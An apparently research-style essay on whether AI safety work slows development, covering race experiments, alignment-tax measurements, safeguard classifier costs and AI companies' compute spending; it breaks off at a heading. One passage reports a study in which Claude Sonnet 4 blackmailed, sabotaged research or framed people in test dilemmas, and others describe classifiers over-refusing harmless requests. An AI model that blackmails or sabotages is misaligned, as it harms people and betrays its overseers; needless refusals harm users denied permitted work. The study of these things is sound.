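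The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it too were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. At 2.4 times the odds, someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70% of the time. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance ($p = 0.057$).

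The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each person's first choice. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further ahead was instead estimated to raise the odds of choosing Unsafe.

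The researchers chose the analyses behind all of these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one. A setback hurt only the player who had it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt competitors and everyone else. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), gave the same kind of race to leading language models and found that they played more extreme strategies than people did.

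### The speed cost is an assumption

The experiment and the models build in the conflict between safety and speed. The experiment's rules make Unsafe faster. *To regulate or not* (2019) likewise assumes that safe development is slower and more expensive. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues assume that higher safety standards are costly and so slow a team down. *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls the trade-off between safety and performance "inherent". These works can show how competition affects firms if safety slows them down, but not whether safety actually slows them down.

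A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much depends on this. Let each unit of safety cost $k$ units of speed, so that a team's score is $c - ks$. The equilibrium safety level becomes

$$s = \frac{\mu}{ken}.$$

With two firms, $\mu = 1$ and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when $k$ is 1, and 33% when $k$ is 0.75. When $k$ is 0.5 or less, both firms choose complete safety, even though they are as hostile as before and safety still slows them down somewhat. Five firms choose complete safety only when $k$ is 0.2 or less. If safety speeds a firm up, $k$ is negative, and firms that want to win have even more reason to be safe.

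Defenders of the models can answer that the assumption is reasonable, because a firm can't use the same chip for safety and speed at once. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn rely on this argument. But a firm can also get chips for safety by diverting them from serving customers. In Gan's race, firms that have to spend five times as much on safety do more capability research than before, and customers lose their service.

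Gan's model and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* rest on a different assumption, that safety improves with time. In Gan's model, each month of safety research makes later models less dangerous. If it didn't, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't make firms slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed speed that firms can't change by spending more. Both models therefore assume much of what Amodei argues about time, and describe how rivals will respond to it.

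So competition alone can't explain why safety slows development. It can turn a small slowdown into a large risk, but safety must already slow development, either because it needs time or because it takes resources away from capability research. None of these papers includes a measurement of how large that slowdown is for real companies, which is the $k$ in the equation.

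## What each view predicts about firms

The four views, labeled time, budget, support and competition in the table, make different predictions about what a firm does when its circumstances change. Company records could therefore contradict some of them.

| Change | Time | Budget | Support | Competition | Shared prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's budget grows | Capability gains more than safety work does, so the firm must wait or become less safe | Speed and safety can both rise, depending on the split | Both rise | Safety rises if the firm leaves its rivals far behind; otherwise much of the money goes to speed | Speed rises (all four) |
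| A deadline moves closer | Safety falls, and extra staff can't prevent it | Safety falls unless the firm adds resources | Skipped checks cost more time later than they save | Safety falls, most of all when a rival caused the deadline | Cutting corners saves time (time, budget, competition) |
| A rival falls behind | The safety work takes as long as before | No change unless managers move resources | Little change | The firm slows down or does more for safety | Little change (time, budget, support) |
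| Safety spending rises and capability spending stays the same | Safety rises a little | Safety rises a lot | Safety rises, and later speed does too | Safety rises, but firms seldom do this alone | Speed doesn't fall (all four) |
| Every firm must run the same safety tests | Rich and poor firms lose about the same time | Firms that spend more on the tests lose less time | Firms lose little time and may gain some | Firms accept tests that none would adopt alone | Safety rises (all four) |

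A company that cuts its tests short to meet a launch date fits three of the views. The tests may have been impossible to speed up, managers may have refused to pay for more testers, or the company may have set the date in response to a rival's launch. The example counts against the support view only if the company didn't later lose the saved time to repairs. To tell the other three views apart, a researcher would need to know whether extra testers would have helped and where the deadline came from.

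Requiring all firms to pass the same tests would help to distinguish the time view from the budget view. In the earlier formula, $T = S + W/n$, the work takes $S$ months in sequence plus $W$ months that $n$ teams can share. Suppose a firm with two teams finishes the tests in eight months, and a firm with eight equally good teams finishes in five. Then $W = 8$ and $S = 4$, so spending more on teams could cut the smaller firm's wait by at most half. If both firms had needed eight months, spending more on teams would not have shortened the wait at all.

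A rule making companies use all their compute for outside customers would not help to choose between the two views. As the AI Futures Project points out, such a rule would amount to a pause. Capability research would stop whichever view is right.

The competition view's most distinctive prediction is that a firm should become more careful when a rival fails, even though its own budget and tests haven't changed. Smaller shifts in the race are harder to interpret. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute for one firm makes a disaster more likely until its rival can hardly compete, unless greater capability makes safety only slightly harder. A firm that becomes less safe after gaining a small advantage is therefore consistent with the competition view.

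Another test is how firms respond to better safety methods, though different versions of the competition view predict different responses. In Gan's model of a race between three firms, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the firms kept their original pace. But they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes it easier for two firms to pace themselves, so firms that had been racing might slow down.

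Several causes can also operate together, and then the risk can't be divided neatly among them. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing only the reward for arriving early lowers it by 63 points. Keeping that reward but making each firm count all the danger its own research adds lowers it by 42. The two effects add up to 105 points, rather than 69, because each cause makes the other worse. A slow test and an impatient rival could combine in the same way.

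### Rich firms can look both fast and careful

A firm with more money can fund more research on both capabilities and safety. Researchers who compare rich and poor firms may therefore find that the fastest firms are also the safest, even though every firm must give up some speed to become safer.

Biologists face this problem with figs. Figs use the same resources to produce seeds and to raise the wasps that pollinate them, so more of one should mean less of the other. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* reports that the trade-off appears only after researchers account for differences in resources between figs.

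*Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities* gives the arithmetic. If two uses $X_1$ and $X_2$ add up to a total $Y$, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(X_1, X_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{var}(Y) - \mathrm{var}(X_1) - \mathrm{var}(X_2)\right].$$

The covariance is positive when the two uses tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. If every firm has the same total, $\mathrm{var}(Y)$ is zero and the covariance is negative, as a trade-off would suggest. If totals differ a lot and firms split them similarly, the covariance is positive.

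Three invented firms each put 10% of their compute into safety. In this example, a firm's speed is the square root of its capability compute, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are three times the square root of its safety compute. The last three rows show choices Firm B could make.

| | Capability compute | Safety compute | Speed | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 81 | 9 | 9 | 90.0% |
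| Firm B | 324 | 36 | 18 | 94.7% |
| Firm C | 729 | 81 | 27 | 96.4% |
| Firm B rushes to meet a deadline | 351 | 9 | 18.7 | 90.0% |
| Firm B moves 36 units from capability to safety | 288 | 72 | 17.0 | 96.2% |
| Firm B buys 90 more units for safety | 324 | 126 | 18 | 97.1% |

Firm B faces a trade-off between speed and safety. When it takes chips from safety to meet a deadline, it gains 4% in speed, but its chance of disaster almost doubles, from 5.3% to 10%. When it moves chips the other way, it becomes safer but loses about 6% of its speed. Comparing the three firms with each other hides this trade-off, because the faster a firm is, the safer it is. Someone who saw only that comparison might conclude that safety makes firms fast, or at least doesn't slow them down.

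This works only if the total budget stays the same. If Firm B doubled its compute and kept the same split, both speed and safety would rise, as they do across the three firms.

Buying new chips for safety hides the lost speed in another way. Firm B's speed stays at 18, but it would have reached 20.3 if the 90 new units had gone to capability research. The company's records would show no slowdown, because the firm gave up a potential increase in speed.

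### Comparing a firm with itself

Management researchers ask separately whether firms that spend more on research do better than firms that spend less, and whether a firm does better in the years when it spends more. Certo, Withers and Semadeni (2017) point out in *A tale of two effects* that the answers can differ in size and even in direction. In *Making Theoretically Informed Choices in Specifying Panel-Data Models*, Ketokivi, Bromiley and Awaysheh (2021) call it an ecological fallacy to conclude that a practice will improve a firm just because firms that use it do better.

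In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, choosing Unsafe moved players forward faster, so risky choices helped to put them ahead. Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers, but this doesn't by itself show that being ahead makes people reckless. Round by round, the effect of being ahead was mixed.

Researchers usually compare a firm with itself by measuring each year's figures against that firm's own average. The textbook chapter *Causal Panel Designs* explains that this removes the influence of anything about the firm that stays the same, such as its founders' long-held attitude to risk. A researcher would still have to measure influences that change, such as an AI company's wealth and the ability of its models, both of which can change greatly within a year.

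A temporary change may also have different effects from a lasting one, as in Ketokivi and colleagues' comparison of a one-year bonus with a permanent difference in pay. Similarly, a company that doubles its safety budget for one quarter may only rent more chips, while one that keeps a large budget for years can train a team. If the short increase achieves little, that is only weak evidence that more spending can't improve safety.

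The best deadline changes to study are those with an outside cause, such as a late delivery of chips or a rival's failed training run, because managers who move a deadline themselves may do so in response to tests that are already going well or badly.

### Safety spending is a poor measure of safety

Companies may spend more on safety because their systems have become more dangerous. *Causal Panel Designs* describes the same problem with police and crime. In data from North Carolina counties, more police was associated with more crime, even when researchers compared each county with itself over time, probably because crime leads counties to hire police. An AI company that increases its safety budget after every serious incident would likewise have its largest budgets around the time of its worst incidents.

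Checking whether safety spending or incidents came first helps only partly, because a company may also spend more when it expects danger. Danger can also affect speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to pace themselves when the risk is higher. Data on such firms could show slow development, high safety spending and many incidents together, even though the slowdown and the spending had both reduced the harm.

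A firm can also spend more on safety without becoming safer. If capability makes safety much harder to achieve, a growing firm has to keep raising the share of its budget that goes to safety just to stay as safe as it was. A company that found a cheaper way to run the same tests could spend less without becoming less safe.

Companies can relabel their projects as safety research, so an outsider could count publications instead, as *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) does. But companies have a commercial reason to keep capability research secret, so their publications may greatly overstate how much of their effort goes to safety.

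Test scores are closer to the outcome, but they can also depend on a company's wealth. Ren and colleagues found that scores on some alignment tests rise with training compute, so a rich company could look safer than a poor one on those tests without doing any extra safety work.

### What companies publish

Developers also choose much of what outsiders can see. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to disclose selectively in model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to publish tests that reveal weak safeguards. If companies release mostly good results, a company that publishes everything can look more dangerous than one that hides its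 failures.

Outside audits don't yet solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reports on these audits differ widely between developers, and even from one report to the next by the same developer. Some analyses suggest that reporting quality has declined, so a drop in reported problems may only mean that companies report less.

More disclosure could change the behaviour that researchers want to study. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that a company might start to race if it learned that a competitor had moved more compute into AI research. Showing compute figures to independent auditors but not to rivals would reduce that danger.

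### Few firms and rare catastrophes

*Causal Panel Designs* explains that the usual estimates of uncertainty in these comparisons need many units, in this case companies, but only a handful compete at the frontier. More years of data help less than more companies would, because one company's results in successive years are not independent. All the leading companies may also change course at once, for example after a new law or a technical breakthrough, leaving no unaffected company to compare them with.

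Catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to reliably distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a careless company has a 2% chance. If six companies operate for five years, the chance of no catastrophe is 74% if all of them are careful and 55% if all of them are careless. A clean record is more likely than not in both cases, so it would be only weak evidence that the companies were careful.

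Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller incidents, which happen more often, but the number a company finds depends on how hard it looks. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects 90% of them, while another has 20 and detects 30%. The first reports nine and the second six, so the second looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents. Auditors could partly correct for this by planting known faults and measuring what share of them each company finds.

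## How much safeguards cost in performance and computing power

Companies differ in wealth as well as safety, so comparisons between them can't easily separate the effects of the two. Researchers can avoid that problem by testing one model before and after they add a safeguard. The difference is called the alignment tax, and it can include worse performance, extra compute for each answer, refusals of harmless requests, or extra weeks of work before release.

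### Training on human preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported one of the best-known early measurements. The researchers started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it to imitate good answers written by people. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model to score answers. They then adjusted the first model to produce answers that scored well.

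People who compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-size GPT-3. However, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage of text), HellaSwag (common sense), and French-to-English translation.

The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of training. Scores improved on all the affected tests and rose above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, while people liked the answers as much as before. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, translation and the second version of SQuAD. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model was a simpler remedy, but it erased much of the gain in preference scores and never fully restored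 the results on DROP and SQuAD.

The training runs for the largest model used about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. That figure leaves out the failed experiments and the pay of about 40 contractors, but Ouyang and colleagues say that the data and all the training runs together still cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

Much of the improvement that came with this small tax was in following instructions. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but when asked to be toxic, it produced much more than GPT-3. A low tax for following instructions is therefore weak evidence about the tax for preventing misuse.

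### Reasoning models

Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers train a model first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. It used three open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters and all built on the same base model.

The researchers trained each model for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two sets. In the first set, DirectRefusal, every harmful question is followed by a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The second set, SafeChain, contains long reasoning about the particular question. The researchers then measured each model's accuracy on GPQA, a PhD-level multiple-choice science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

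| | GPQA before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Before any reasoning training, the base model scored 40.4% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. Reasoning training therefore made the models more capable and less safe, without anyone taking resources away from safety. This is the kind of technical trade-off that $\theta$ represents in the model by Jensen and colleagues. DirectRefusal then made the models safer than the base model, but removed all their gains on GPQA.

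Safety training did similar damage in mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a school competition, s1.1-32B solved 12 before safety training, 4 after training with DirectRefusal and 9 after training with SafeChain. Its average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain.

A shortage of chips can't explain these losses, because the safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. The choice of training examples mattered much more. s1.1-32B lost about half a point of average accuracy for each one-point drop in harmful answers when trained on DirectRefusal, but only about a quarter of a point when trained on SafeChain. However, SafeChain left 30.8% of the answers harmful, and removing the rest might have reduced accuracy more per point.

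The results for the other two models make it look unlikely that a given gain in safety always brings the same loss in reasoning. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA (two questions out of 198), while its rate of harmful answers fell by nearly nine points. LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek32B lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written anyway.

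They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way, but they deliberately simplified the process. DeepSeek says it continued to improve its R1 model's reasoning during the same stage of training that made the model more helpful and harmless. Some of the loss may also come from teaching a model to stop thinking early, whatever the subject. Researchers could test this by training the same models on equally short answers to harmless questions.

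Later work has tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) confirms that the tax exists and argues that the loss is worse when safety examples differ from a model's own way of writing. It also describes other remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. One earlier study it cites got a better trade-off with shorter reasoning in the safety examples, so shortness alone probably doesn't explain why DirectRefusal did so much damage.

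*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes training in three stages. The first teaches the model to reason about safety. The second selects examples of moderate difficulty, and the third rewards the model for answers that meet several automatically checked standards. The aim is to improve safety without any loss of general ability. The paper measures the tax as

$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr),$$

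where $J$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before safety training and $\theta$ for its parameters afterwards. The tax can therefore be zero.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from safety training. This definition assumes an answer to what researchers are still trying to settle, which is whether the loss is inevitable. But the survey also reports that the best remedies left only a slight loss. One of them, model merging, combines a model's parameters from before and after safety training.

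*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against treating the loss as unavoidable. Its survey finds that studies of the loss measure different parts of the trade-off, under different kinds of training and testing. It recommends measuring safety, usefulness and people's preferences together. In Huang and colleagues' results, for example, someone who looked only at harmful answers would choose DirectRefusal and miss the collapse in reasoning.

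### The falling cost of classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a second system that monitors it. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons, and block what they flag. They don't make the main model worse at reasoning, but they use compute and sometimes block harmless requests.

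The prototype substantially reduced performance and required much more computing power, as Anthropic acknowledged in February 2025. An improved version used a smaller model as the classifier. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations.

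A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones.

| System | Extra compute, relative to the older design | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
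| Probe first, with a classifier added for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first change was to read the request and the answer together. This gave better protection, but it meant running a larger model over the answers, which increased the computing power needed by half.

The next design saved compute by checking most exchanges only once. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a stronger one that used roughly three times as much compute. Because the small classifier didn't refuse anything, it could flag many harmless exchanges without annoying customers. Newer models and more efficient software also contributed to the saving.

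The small classifier still had to read every exchange, and it accounted for about 77% of the computation the safeguards still required. The last design replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to calculations the main model already makes while writing its answer. For one open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. In a month of tests on customers' requests, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier.

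Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% for requests to Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% in the first published version. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. Testers found serious weaknesses less often in the last design than in any of the others, so the protection didn't get worse.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the fall about 32%. The 0.38% figure, from 2025, was measured on conversations, which can each contain many requests, and this may explain some of the difference. The last design refuses about 12 to 14 more requests in every 100,000 than the two before it, but uses much less compute.

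These figures cover running the classifiers but leave out most of the work of developing them. The paper has 29 authors, and testing the last design alone took an estimated 1,736 hours. That is about ten months of work for one person, but a company can shorten the wait by paying more testers to work at once.

### A stronger model makes refusals common again

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model capable enough in biology and cybersecurity to need much broader safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly".

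The 5% is a share of sessions, while the earlier 0.05% is a share of requests. If a session contains 20 requests and each has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions are affected. Presumably, some of the requests that triggered the safeguards were dangerous. Refusals may therefore have risen by less than the two figures suggest, but Anthropic says that it blocked many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch.

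Losses also differ widely between users, which an average does not show. Most sessions lost nothing, but a biologist could lose access to the new model for nearly all of a day's work. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows the model's fallback rate as 100% on ProgramBench, one of the tests. Because of these fallbacks, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model. Its best scores were measured without the safeguards, so they can overstate the performance a particular customer receives.

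Later in June, after a US government order took the model offline, Anthropic trained another classifier for cybersecurity. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. It also says that in the month before launch it had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on these safeguards. This is an example of the budget trade-off, because those people had to leave their other work, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of it was capability research.

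Anthropic also restricted help with developing advanced AI, and at first hid this restriction from users, some of whom objected. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. The spokesperson also warned of more false alarms while Anthropic refined its classifiers.

By August, Anthropic had reduced the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the several weeks of work this took. Staff rewrote the rules that define a dangerous request, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples, and then retrained and tested the classifier. Professional requests in areas such as virology and drug development still went to a less capable model.

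Anthropic estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". It launched with a crude classifier instead, which avoided that delay but led to refusals for some users. Safeguards that cause little delay can therefore still cause many refusals, and a study that measures only one of these effects will underestimate the safeguards' total burden.

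The amount of text to check is growing too. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and on the files, search results and stored memories that the models use. A safeguard that uses the same computing power for each word will use more for each request when an AI agent reads hundreds of pages to answer one question.

### The cost of teaching better behaviour

Classifiers look for dangerous content, but they aren't designed to stop a model from acting badly for reasons of its own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how much training it takes to prevent that. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average.

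The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens, of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of these examples.

In a very different set of examples, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of these examples, about 2 million words, achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of examples close to the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

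The amount of data was therefore a poor guide to the result. Doubling the budget for the first kind of example might have achieved little, while a better idea cut the data needed by a factor of 28. The company had to find that saving by experiment, and Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of the data was one of the most important parts of the work.

Training on examples close to the test reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas but not in a separate, broader set of automated audits, whereas the advice examples improved behaviour in both. Anthropic had used the narrower kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A company that relied on the original test would have thought it had made its model safe with few resources, and would have made the remaining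 problem harder to detect.

The researchers had some success training models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits lasted through a later stage of training that rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers are less sure that the benefits would last through other kinds of training, and they don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

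AI may also reduce the labour that safeguards require. In August 2026, Anthropic reported early success with AI agents that designed training to correct 10 kinds of misbehaviour in other models. The company thinks such automation could soon be practical, but it hadn't tested whether the improvements persist through long training on other tasks.

### From a cheaper safeguard to a faster company

The compute a safeguard uses slows AI development only if it is taken from capability research. Gan's reference case allocates 50% of a company's compute to capability research and 45% to serving customers. A classifier that adds 23.7% to the compute needed to serve customers would then use about 10.7% of the company's total. If all of that came from capability research, and the pace of research grows with the square root of its compute, research would slow by about 11%. If the classifier added only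 1%, research would slow by less than half a percent.

Long-run speed depends more on how the performance loss from safety training changes over time than on its size in any one model. Suppose that safety training always lowers a model's score on some test by 7 points, and that new models gain 2 points a month. A company's safe models are then three and a half months behind its unsafe ones, but they improve at the same rate. If the loss grew by one point every month, the safe models would improve only half as fast.

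The classifiers are the best evidence here for the view that budgets and effort decide how much developers must give up for safety. Between early 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic cut the computing power they use by about 96% while improving the protection. Nobody had to slow capability research in proportion to the safety gained, as they would have if speed and safety traded off at a fixed rate.

The same history partly supports the view that safety takes time. The design that needed less computing power arrived a year after the first published version, and each design built on lessons from the one before. More staff might have shortened that gap, but the published figures don't show by how much. Fable 5 then needed new safeguards, and its users waited about two months for a more precise biology classifier.

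Classifiers with low overhead are also a poor basis for predicting the overhead of controlling much stronger systems. Developers can list the requests about weapons that a classifier should block, collect examples and count its mistakes. They have no such list for an AI that may pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and its good behaviour in tests may not last outside them. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they warn that their methods could become less effective as models grow more capable. They still call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem, and nobody can measure the overhead of safeguards for it until those safeguards exist.

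## What AI companies spend on safety, and whether the safest are slower

A company may give safety research few chips because the work needs few, or because its managers would rather use them for something else. Its accounts could help show which, but they usually give the total cost of its compute and only a rough breakdown of its uses. Outsiders know more about how companies compare on safety, and can check whether the companies with the best safety ratings have fallen behind.

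### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information, a technology news outlet. Near the end of that year, Anthropic expected revenue of \$4.5 billion and a loss of \$5.2 billion before items such as interest and tax, which implies expenses of \$9.7 billion. It spent \$4.1 billion on training models. Its gross margin was 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or \$2.7 billion. The remaining \$2.9 billion paid for staff and everything else.

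For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI reports \$3 billion for training, \$1.8 billion for serving customers, and \$1 billion of research compute whose cost OpenAI spread over several years. Training and research therefore made up between 62% and 69% of the total, depending on how much of that \$1 billion is counted toward 2024.

Gan worked out limits for Anthropic from the accounts it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

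| Share of compute spending | Research, training and other uses | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (Epoch AI) | 62–69% | 31–38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Gan) | at least 62% | at most 38% (paying customers) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Gan) | at least 73% | at most 27% (paying customers) |

The two estimates for Anthropic in 2025 differ only slightly, perhaps because Epoch AI relied on projections. Gan's figures suggest that paying customers received a smaller share in 2026, but both figures are upper limits, so the true share could have been 25% in both periods.

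None of these figures shows safety spending separately. Computing power used to test whether a model deceives its developers falls under research or training, as does computing power used to make the model better at mathematics. The classifiers that check customers' requests probably fall under the cost of serving customers. Anthropic could have used 2% or 20% of its compute for safety and reported the same totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers five leading developers, combines research, training and service to customers in a single estimate for each company.

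In its accounts, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning it can move chips between uses. This supports the view that managers choose how much compute safety research gets. But Anthropic also warns that it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment that no longer suits its needs if they change, so it can't move every chip freely.

The accounts also suggest that one of Gan's plans would reduce the value of the service to paying customers more than his main comparison implies. In that comparison, customers start with 45% of compute and give up about 10 percentage points to safety research, which lowers the value of the service by 11.5%. If paying customers start with 27% and give up all the chips themselves, they lose over a third of their compute and, by the same formula, about 20% of the service's value. Anthropic could reduce this loss by also taking chips from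 free users or from capability research. Gan's model favours taking them from capability research once research uses more than about 64% of compute.

Total spending is growing so fast that a safety budget can shrink as a share without anyone cutting it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than Epoch AI estimates the company spent on compute in all of 2025. If spending grows fourfold in a year, a safety team that starts with 8% of it and keeps the same budget in dollars ends the year with 2%. To keep its 8% share, the team would need four times the money.

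### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of compute for safety is OpenAI's. According to Gan, the company pledged in 2023 to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligence.

The words "secured to date" made this a much smaller promise than 20% of all the company's compute. Suppose OpenAI set aside a fifth of the chips it had in 2023 for alignment research and kept them there for four years, while its total compute tripled every year. The share for alignment would fall from 20% to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.2% by the end. Alignment would get about 1.1% of OpenAI's total compute over the four years, so a promise of 20% of all compute would have provided 18 times as much. The tripling is an illustrative assumption based on how fast OpenAI's spending is growing now. The pledge would have been larger if "secured" included chips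 that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

In 2024, reports said that OpenAI had refused its alignment team's requests for compute, and members of the team left. If the reports are right, managers' decisions about chips held the team back. That supports the view that the trade-off is a choice about resources, at least for one team at one company. It doesn't show that more chips would have made OpenAI's models much safer, because the team might soon have run into a different limit, such as the number of experiments it had to do in sequence. The refusals suggest that OpenAI's managers expected the chips to be more useful elsewhere.

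### Staff and donations

Safety headcounts are almost as scarce as compute figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies how many full-time-equivalent technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions, so even this figure gives little information about research on controlling more powerful systems.

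OpenAI and Anthropic named their safety teams but did not say how many people were on them, so the lists show which problems the companies work on but not how many people they assign to each. OpenAI's list includes groups that test for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside models and try to automate alignment research. The index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has committed \$25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least \$1 billion of that within a year. It didn't say how much of the commitment was for resilience, which includes independent testing and industry standards as well as basic safety research, so the total doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on making its own models safe. The money could still improve safety without slowing OpenAI's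 research, since the foundation can pay outside researchers without taking chips from the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

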